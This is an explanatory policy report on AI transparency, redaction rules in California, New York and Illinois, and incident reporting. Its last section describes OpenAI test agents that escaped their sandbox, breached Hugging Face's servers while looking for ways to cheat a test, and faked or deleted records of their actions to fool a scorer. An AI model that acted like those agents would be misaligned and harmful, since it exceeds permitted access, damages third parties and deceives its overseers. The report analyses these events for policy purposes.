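# When AI safety goals conflict with transparency or fairness rules

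## Safety, transparency and fairness duties, and how they come to conflict

Companies that develop AI systems have transparency, fairness and safety duties, which come from statutes, the terms on which governments buy software, and the companies' own policies. Transparency duties call for openness about how a system works and what its developer knows about its risks. Fairness duties protect people from discrimination. Safety duties call for preventing harm, whether from an attacker, dangerous knowledge or a wrong answer. A developer can usually meet all of these duties, but they conflict when a document that the public is entitled to read would also help a criminal, or when a change that makes a system treat two groups more equally also makes its answers less accurate.

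### What the duties are for

Transparency lets people outside a company check it. California's policy working group on frontier AI drew this lesson from the tobacco industry in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). In 1954 cigarette makers paid for public statements that stressed scientific uncertainty, while their privately funded research reinforced the link between smoking and disease. AI developers also know more about their models' risks than anyone else does. California's AB 2013, a 2024 law, imposes a typical transparency duty by requiring developers of generative AI to tell the public about their training data. Disclosure does not repair harm by itself, as the working group acknowledged, but it lets regulators, courts and journalists act.

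Fairness rules protect people from discrimination based on sex, race, age, disability or another legally protected characteristic. Suppose an employer ranks job applicants with a model trained on ten years of its hiring records, and the model scores women lower because the employer hired few of them. That result may be unlawful even though nobody intended it. Lawyers use the term disparate impact for a neutral-looking practice that produces worse outcomes for a protected group. The usual technical remedy is debiasing, which means changing a model, its data or its outputs to reduce differences in how it treats groups.

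Safety covers three goals in these disputes. The first is security, which protects computers and the AI models themselves, as when a company restricts access to its most valuable model so that a foreign intelligence service cannot steal it. The second is limiting dangerous knowledge, so that a chatbot does not explain to a would-be terrorist how to grow a pathogen. The third is reliable and truthful output, which matters when a nurse asks a model for a drug dose, for example. Fairness rules conflict most with truthfulness. If a disease is twice as common in one ethnic group as in another, an accurate risk model will give the first group higher scores on average, and a rule requiring equal averages would make some of the scores wrong.

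### Frontier models and their paperwork

Many of the disputes concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, such a model "could help cure disease or design the next pandemic." Lawmakers need a measurable way to define these models, and several have chosen the amount of computing used in training. California's SB 53, a 2025 law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the first.

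A model's weights are the very large set of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by retraining it until it no longer refuses harmful requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

Developers and outside testers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers describe this work publicly in two kinds of document. A safety framework sets out how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. SB 53 sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A system card describes the abilities, testing and safeguards of one model. Companies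 have differed in how much they promise to disclose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a scored comparison, found that three companies committed to ongoing public disclosure of their risk assessments, while most only listed the kinds of risk they consider.

### The case for openness

Outsiders find errors that insiders miss. The California working group pointed out that thousands of people are willing to test AI models, far more than any company employs, and that they have more varied backgrounds and no commercial tie to the developer. Without them, safety claims can go unexamined. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, ran a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment (the problem of keeping a capable system's behaviour compatible with human values) and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external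 attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers coded by one person is thin evidence, but even the upper end of the statistical range for the share of papers citing such checks was only 28%.

Cryptographers have long held a stricter view of what should stay secure after publication. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher must not depend on the secrecy of its design, and that it should do no harm if the design falls into enemy hands. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can change at will, has to stay secret. Kerckhoffs's principle has two practical justifications. Experts who study a published design find weaknesses that its inventor overlooked. A design that thousands of people use will also leak sooner or later, and replacing it takes far more work than issuing new keys.

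The principle is therefore to keep few secrets and choose ones that are easy to change, not to publish everything. An AI developer can follow it for much of its security by describing its defences in outline and changing the passwords after a leak. The principle is hard to apply to model weights, which are huge and expensive to produce. A developer can train a new model after a theft, but the thief's copy will still work.

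### The case for secrecy

Some true information is dangerous even when its owner designs the system around it well. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) named this problem, defining an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables somebody to cause it. The simplest type is the data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard arises without such detail, when the general idea is enough to guide a well-prepared person. An attention hazard can come from facts already published. An adversary has to search among countless ways of doing harm, and a list of what the defenders fear most shortens the search. A report on which weapons-related task a model performed best could have the same effect.

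Bostrom did not conclude that secrecy should be the rule, and argued that the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because the benefits of knowledge are so much larger. Clumsy attempts to suppress information draw attention to it. Policies that restrict information have also often served special interests, which gives outsiders reason to doubt insiders who say information is too dangerous to share.

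### When each argument holds

In a 2004 article summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire tried to reconcile two conflicting maxims, "no security through obscurity" and "loose lips sink ships". He compared how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. He favoured openness when disclosure tells attackers little and teaches defenders a lot, as with open-source software. He favoured secrecy when disclosure would tip off attackers and defenders already have a chain of command to spread the fix, as in war. A hidden trap also works well against a first attack but badly against someone who can probe it a thousand times without penalty. Anyone can send a public chatbot a thousand differently worded requests, so hiding how its filters work gives only limited protection.

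Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, broke the two sides down further. For attackers, they asked whether they would get the knowledge without publication and whether they could use it. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves. For defenders, they asked whether a remedy exists and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

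By this measure, the case for disclosing a software flaw is strong. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw on their own. The case for publishing how to make a pathogen is weak, because some viruses, such as HIV, have no vaccine, and publication then helps only attackers. A weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003 falls between the two, because it could be fixed, but only by replacing the locks. Released model weights are closer to the pathogen. A developer can take down the download page but cannot patch or recall the copies on other people's machines.

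For this reason Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against borrowing their rules from computer security. The California working group later drew on that field anyway, writing that experience there "strongly suggests" that obscurity will not work for AI. But it recommended only that general facts about risk can be public, while details of a particular vulnerability should go first to those able to fix it. That is sound for flaws that somebody can fix, but it gives little help with a weapon recipe, which cannot be patched.

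AI has since weakened part of the software example. Attackers can now use language models to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs. Silvanovich (2026) wrote *Policy and Disclosure* for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in other companies' software, and called zero a reasonable though imperfect estimate of the time attackers need to do this. Users who have not yet installed the update are therefore exposed almost as soon as it appears. Attackers may not even need the patch. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, the security writer Schneier (2026) quoted a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch was out, with only a rough idea of what the flaw concerned. In Bostrom's terms, what used to be a data hazard has become an idea hazard. But the same tools also make secrecy useful for less time, because several people, some of them hostile,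 are now more likely to find the same flaw independently. Silvanovich concluded that vendors must repair flaws faster.

### Public safety and commercial secrecy

Laws tend to list quite different reasons for withholding information in one sentence. For example, SB 53's redaction clause lets developers protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety and national security by removing information from documents they must publish. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to protect.

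Swire returned to this in a second article. As Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* explains, he treated an organisation's security and competitive motives as two largely independent calculations. Bostrom likewise lists the threat from an enemy separately from the threat to a firm's intellectual property. For example, a company's mix of training texts may be very valuable to a rival but useless to a terrorist. A phrase that gets past the safeguards of every leading chatbot has no commercial value to the companies, but publishing it before they have a fix could hurt a lot of people. Model weights are sensitive for both security and competitive reasons.

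Commercial secrets and dangerous knowledge also call for different remedies. The California working group argued that a company can share commercial secrets with a government at little risk if the government protects them properly, and that publishing what competitors already know does almost no harm. With dangerous knowledge, every additional reader adds some risk, including the reader at the agency, so it may be better to leave the detail out of the file. Developers also have a motive to present commercial secrets as safety matters, because the public more readily forgives secrecy for safety reasons. Outsiders cannot tell which reason applies unless the law requires the developer to state it.

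### Ways to settle a conflict

Rules have six main ways of dealing with a clash of duties, and many laws combine several of them.

- Publish in full. This suits general information about risks, above all where other models have already shown the same risks.
- Redact. The developer publishes the document with passages removed. Readers at least know that the document exists, and a well-drafted clause obliges the developer to explain the gaps.
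- Use tiered disclosure, which gives full information to a regulator or a vetted evaluator and less to the public. Everything then depends on whether the privileged reader has the time and skill to read it.
- Delay. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives a vendor 90 days to repair a flaw, after which the team publishes the details whether or not a patch exists. The period is due to fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The AI developer Anthropic is making a similar cut: Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens its own 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Delay works only if the danger passes. Anthropic will still negotiate a timetable for flaws in critical infrastructure, which owners cannot always repair in a month, and for a pathogen the right date might never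 come.
- Exempt. The European Union's AI Act frees open models from some transparency duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.
- Allow the conduct if the developer discloses it. A newspaper may print a paid article if it labels it as advertising. On the same pattern, a rule could let a developer steer its model's answers provided that it tells buyers so. This answers disputes over fairness and accuracy better than disputes over secrets, where disclosure is itself the danger.

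Navaie arranges four of these options for research findings on a scale: public release, redaction, controlled access, and temporary restriction followed by release. The proposal also includes a procedure for deciding whether a finding is an information hazard, which matters because the scale alone does not settle who chooses among the options.

### Four questions for every case

Some conflicts are smaller than they first appear when the duty is read closely. For example, SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but a summary does not have to include the test questions.

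A serious assessment of the harm compliance could do covers who would be hurt and how, whether attackers already have the information, and whether anyone could repair the damage afterwards. It also separates harm to the public from harm to the developer's sales.

The developer usually decides what to withhold or change, at least at first. It understands the material best, but it also has the most to lose from an embarrassing disclosure.

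The check on that decision may be a regulator with access to the full text, an outside evaluator, a court, or a public record of each exception. Project Zero uses a public record. It may withhold details past its deadline if publishing them would probably cause very widespread harm that a delay would help prevent. It lists every such exception publicly and has granted five in twelve years.

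## Published safety frameworks and what companies may redact: California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk but lets them redact sensitive passages first. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same month, but its main duties don't begin until 2028. The three laws share most of their wording, including the redaction clause. Their main difference is whether anyone outside the company ever reads the redacted passages.

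### What California requires developers to publish

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, meaning companies that train frontier models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. Such a company must publish a safety framework on its website. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model capable of catastrophic harm, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and its protection of unreleased weights against theft. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

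Each company decides what to commit to in its safety framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on the bill, noted that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But if a large developer doesn't follow its own framework, that is itself a violation. So is a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

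A developer must also publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. For smaller developers, the report is a short list of facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card that contains all this satisfies the requirement.

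Those reports cover models that a company releases to others. A company can also run a powerful model internally, where the model might, for example, get around the controls meant to supervise it. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, and the office may show them only to staff who need them. Reports of critical safety incidents go to the same office and are also exempt from public-records requests.

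An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made the internal-use assessments public. The committee's analysis lists the move to confidentiality among several changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns, along with dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The legislature's stated reason for confidentiality was that such documents may contain information that could threaten public safety. But even the state receives only a summary, and SB 53 does not require developers to give a full risk assessment to anyone.

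### How the redaction clause works

SB 53 allows redactions only where they are necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Suppose a company promises in its framework to add safeguards once a model can correct a novice's mistakes in growing a virus, and describes the laboratory problems it uses to test for this. It could redact the problems on public-safety grounds, because they would show a reader which steps are hard. It could redact its scoring method as a trade secret if rivals would gain from having it. The necessity requirement should stop the company from redacting a result just because it is embarrassing, but nobody reviews its judgement before publication.

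A developer that redacts information must describe in the published version what kind of information it removed and why, but only as far as the concern behind the redaction permits. That limit makes sense for weapons information, since a precise label can itself be a clue. But the law sets no minimum for the explanation, so a note reading "trade secret: evaluation method" might be enough.

The developer must then keep the unredacted information for five years, but SB 53 gives no official a right to ask for it during that time. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and a document with unnecessary redactions is arguably not compliant. The Attorney General could presumably seek the missing passages through the court in that suit, but somebody would first have to suspect a problem from the redacted version alone or hear of one from an employee.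 The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

The redaction clause covers only documents that a developer publishes. It doesn't cover the confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services, so a developer has no statutory right to redact them. However, the developer writes the summaries and can decide how much to include.

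*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes SB 53 as an attempt to trust companies to design their own safeguards while enabling government bodies to verify their claims. The law as enacted leaves redactions largely to companies' judgment, with very little verification.

### New York's rule-making office and Illinois's auditors

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 included a stronger check, requiring large developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Negotiators then replaced much of the text with California's wording (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Governor Kathy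 Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) removes the right of access and repeats California's redaction clause almost word for word. It requires slightly more detail in the framework and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

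New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The office may consider further reporting requirements, and the law gives sending frameworks to the office as an example. A rule could perhaps require the unredacted version, since the redaction clause applies only to what a developer publishes. The act exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from public-records requests but does not mention frameworks, so companies that wanted to keep an unredacted framework secret would have to rely on the general exceptions in public-records law.

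Of the three states, only Illinois gives an outsider the right to see everything. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier-model safety and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

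The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. The audit covers compliance with the whole section of the act that contains the redaction clause, so the auditor can in principle report that a redaction was unjustified.

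The developer then publishes a summary of the findings and a copy of the audit report "with appropriate redactions". The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy. If they ask for access to the report, the developer may again redact it. The act doesn't require developers to give officials unredacted audit reports, yet it exempts any that officials hold from public-records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to have some.

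| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Body that receives internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Outsider entitled to the unredacted framework | None | None, unless the office makes a rule | The annual auditor |
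| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### How trade secrets could hide safety facts

In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, the legal scholar Hattingh (2025) criticised the redaction clauses while the three laws and a similar Michigan bill were still drafts. Hattingh accepted that companies need some protection but objected to how much the drafts gave them. Trade-secret law covers a very wide range of information, including a model's design, its training data and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a company has achieved a particular capability can qualify.

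This breadth causes problems even when a company is honest. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents a very efficient safety test, which a competitor could reconstruct just from knowing the basic premise. The developer could lawfully remove the whole procedure from its framework. Readers would then know that a test exists but could not judge how good it was. A general description of a test also sometimes reveals little about the danger, so readers may need details that are clearly valuable secrets.

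Companies can also claim trade secrecy too broadly. Courts usually decide whether something is a trade secret only after somebody sues, and until then a company has a strong incentive to treat doubtful cases as secrets. Hattingh argued that without a way to test these claims, the law in effect presumes that each redaction is valid.

Hattingh proposed a public-interest exception to address honest but harmful secrecy. Under it, a developer could not cite trade secrecy to withhold information the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or the developer's methods for managing them. The developer could still withhold that information on public-safety or national-security grounds. The law could also list items that always stay secret, such as model weights.

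Hattingh outlined a procedure for dealing with excessive secrecy claims. The developer would send its redactions and reasons to the Attorney General for review. If the Attorney General objected, the developer could defend itself or suggest another way of informing the public, and would then publish a corrected version. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government challenge secrecy claims in this way, and members of the public can petition for a challenge. Several states have similar rules for fracking.

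None of the three enacted laws contains either proposal. The final texts give less access to unredacted documents than the drafts Hattingh criticised. Every state's draft except California's would have let the Attorney General request the unredacted document, but neither New York nor Illinois kept that power. Illinois kept its auditors, but Hattingh doubted that private auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle trade secret disputes. The enacted law requires them to know about frontier model safety, which is a different skill from judging trade secret claims.

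### When forced disclosure takes property

Hattingh also worried about how these clauses would affect later laws. American law treats trade secrets as property, and the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Publishing a secret destroys its commercial value, so a law that forces publication can amount to a taking. This often depends on whether the company had what courts call a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the information would stay secret.

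The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides, and a new law allowed the agency to disclose such data to protect health or the environment. According to Hattingh, the Supreme Court held that disclosure was a taking for data Monsanto had submitted under an earlier assurance of secrecy, but not for data it submitted after the law changed, without that assurance.

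In 2002, the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, went further in a case that Philip Morris brought against Massachusetts. The state wanted the power to publish the ingredients of tobacco products where this could reduce risks to public health. Although the state had not promised secrecy, the court found that the company could reasonably expect it, because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret.

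Hattingh fears that AI developers will one day make the same argument. If states let them redact trade secrets without exception for years, courts could come to protect their expectation of secrecy. The risk is real, but *Monsanto* also suggests that states can limit it by adding a public-interest exception. The exception would give companies notice, so those that develop new methods afterwards could not easily claim that they relied on the old rule. AI methods go out of date much faster than cigarette recipes, so a delay in adding the exception might deprive the public of only a few years of information.

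States can also compensate the company or make disclosure a condition of a benefit such as registration. New York and Illinois already bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. A legislature could add a further condition to that filing requirement, though a court might ask whether a company that must disclose or leave the state really has a choice.

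### The developers' case for protection

Developers spend heavily on methods that competitors could copy from a good description. If developers had to publish every test in full, they would have less reason to invent new ones or record exactly how they work. Disclosure can also reveal commercial plans, since a test for a new ability suggests that the company is developing that ability. A framework must also explain how the company protects its model weights, and too much detail would help a thief. Senator Scott Wiener, SB 53's author, defended the bill partly by saying that companies would publish their frameworks "in redacted form to protect intellectual property".

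Flexibility is another argument for a light law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three states and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The industry is divided. Anthropic supported SB 53, while the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed it. In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called for California's rules to go beyond reporting (Fortune, 2026).

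Companies have a good case for keeping model designs and training methods secret, because the public often learns little about risk from them. The case is weaker for safety tests. If a rival copies a better test for biological danger, the inventor loses an advantage but the rival's model becomes safer. A company that doesn't want to publish a test could still share it with the government in confidence. The California working group considered this fairly safe, but the enacted laws make almost no use of it.

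### What OpenAI published, and what a watchdog found missing

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows that a developer can withhold a great deal without redacting anything. The 20-page document, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53, carries no redaction notice. It describes the protection of model weights in general terms, such as encryption, monitoring and approval by several people. It refers to preset test scores that would suggest a model has become more dangerous, but does not give them. OpenAI describes the document as the public summary of a fuller framework that it maintains under European rules.

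SB 53 requires a company to justify what it removes from a document, but not details it never included. Hattingh's exception would not change this much because, as Hattingh acknowledged, developers would still have wide freedom over what to include. One company's framework cannot establish how others use the clause, but it suggests that redaction is often unnecessary because a general description serves the same purpose and attracts less attention.

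The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by failing to follow its own safety framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

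The September 2026 allegation concerns missing risk ratings. The *Frontier Governance Framework* names four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It sorts models into tiers from one to three by how dangerous they are. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the Midas Project's finding that OpenAI had published no tiers for three releases since May: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, has no assessment for loss of control.

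OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. That reply is hard to reconcile with the newer document's text, which names it as OpenAI's framework under California's law. The text also says that the two policies together describe the company's practices, so OpenAI could argue that an assessment under either one counts. However, the Preparedness Framework apparently does not provide for an assessment of loss of control.

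OpenAI has some better defences in the framework's wording. OpenAI commits to estimating risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". The framework lists no tiers for harmful manipulation, so the complaint is weak on that category, and it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. However, it also states that OpenAI currently estimates the probability and severity of loss of control, and that OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable.

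OpenAI owed the public a summary if it assessed these models for loss of control under the *Frontier Governance Framework*. If it did not assess them, it would have to show that the framework allowed it to skip the assessment. The redaction clause is unlikely to excuse an unexplained omission, because a developer that redacts has to give notice and a reason. Based on the published evidence, the Midas Project has a serious case on loss of control, but only the Attorney General can take it to court.

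Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that companies can choose their own rules and need only follow them. This gives them a reason to promise less. If OpenAI had never published tiers for loss of control, the Midas Project could not have accused it of leaving them out. The Carnegie report lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law. A minimum level would give companies less to gain from being vague.

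## Reporting dangerous incidents: OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach

The three state laws that make developers publish safety frameworks also require them to report dangerous incidents confidentially to a state agency. The first serious test of that duty came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), and some of them broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the breach itself, although it arguably had no duty to report it under state AI law.

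### The breach and the two announcements

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share open-weight models and datasets. OpenAI was using a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym to test how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could attack software. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. It ran the models as agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet.

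The agents reached the internet from July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They were looking for ways to cheat on the test, and nobody had told them to attack a real company.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and contacted the FBI (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). On July 16 it announced that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, but it did not know which model powered the system (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged its agents on July 19, and on July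 20 its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had collected. The companies compared evidence and realized they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Only California's law was in force in July, but all three states define a critical safety incident identically. Under the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, the term covers four kinds of event:

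- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

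*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) tests the breach against each category. The two that require death or injury don't apply, because nobody was hurt. Under the category for catastrophic risk, SB 53 counts an unsupervised cyberattack, or a model's escape from its developer's control, as a possible route to catastrophe. The breach was that kind of event, but it was much too small to meet the law's threshold.

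The remaining possibility is deception, and the law requires every element of it to be present. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. If the agents had simply used every available means to solve the task, that might not be deception.

The evidence of deception is now stronger. OpenAI invited researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which they published on August 26, found that the agents had researched ways to fake, edit or delete records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the researchers evaluated contained successful fakes, all of them small. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly expected to read the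 records. OpenAI could argue that tricking a test's scorer is different from subverting its own monitoring. But the investigators needed those records to reconstruct the attack, so a court might not accept the distinction.

SB 53 excludes an evaluation only if it was designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI designed this one to elicit hacking in a controlled setting, so Arnold and Llerena thought the exclusion arguably did not apply. Some press accounts suggested a broader exclusion, including KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

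They thought increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest element to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of mass casualties. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities also adds some risk, and the law does not define how much is material. But OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented" and wrote that it showed abilities seen in tests carrying over to real systems. Both readings are reasonable, and a company that prefers not to report can choose the narrower one.

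California's officials also took the narrower reading. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. METR published its evidence of faked records 16 days later. The timing illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the definition, which is that a developer must establish deception and increased risk before it has to report, even though reporting is meant to help establish such facts.

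### What a report contains and who may read it

A report would have given the state very little information anyway. SB 53 requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more but doesn't have to.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours, starting when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. OpenAI announced the incident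 a day after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, well within all the ordinary deadlines.

The public can't request incident reports in California or New York, so it gets only an annual summary from each state. Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor anonymised, combined information about incidents. New York's annual summaries start a year later. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a summary detailed enough to be useful may also identify the company, and officials will be tempted to keep it vague.

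The states differ more over sharing reports with other governments. California's office and its Attorney General may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Before sharing a report, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The provision does not list other states or foreign governments as recipients, and it does not mention sharing the periodic summaries of risks from internal use. New York's office may send both incident reports and these summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and the documents remain exempt from New York's public-records law.

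Arnold and Llerena criticised the limits on sharing internal-use assessments. State agencies often lack the expertise to judge a threat to national security, and a warning about an unreleased model does little good if the agency that receives it can't act on it or pass it on. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposed that states could exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York is well placed to start because its AI office sits inside its financial regulator. But a secure platform would not by itself widen California's list of recipients, so New York might find it easier to send information than to receive it.

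### Reasons for secrecy, and what publicity added

Confidentiality was clearly useful in this case. The agents had exploited flaws in another company's software that its maker did not know about, and other users of the software were at risk until they had a fix. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maker privately and did not name the product publicly until a week after its first announcement. OpenAI also withheld from its technical report the name of one outside company whose service the agents had misused.

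A subtler reason is that publicity can discourage candour, because a company that volunteers an embarrassing account attracts more criticism than one that keeps quiet. METR acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing choices, although it stood by its conclusions. Publicity presumably influences a company's lawyers more than it does an independent investigator. For this reason, Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymise some reports.

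OpenAI also had intellectual property to protect. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chain of thought, the text a reasoning model produces while working towards its answer. OpenAI let METR publish only 30 passages word for word, so METR paraphrased others. Their agreement let OpenAI redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR was free to say whether important material was missing, and it said none was, except where the report noted otherwise. This is a better check than SB 53 provides for redacted safety frameworks, because no outsider sees what a company removes from those.

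Most of what outsiders now know came out because of publicity. OpenAI promised further findings in its first announcement, but outside experts quickly published questions it had left unanswered. By July 24 the company had committed to a public technical report (Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). The next day Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called on OpenAI for "radical transparency" and asked it to release the details for others in the industry to study (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*).

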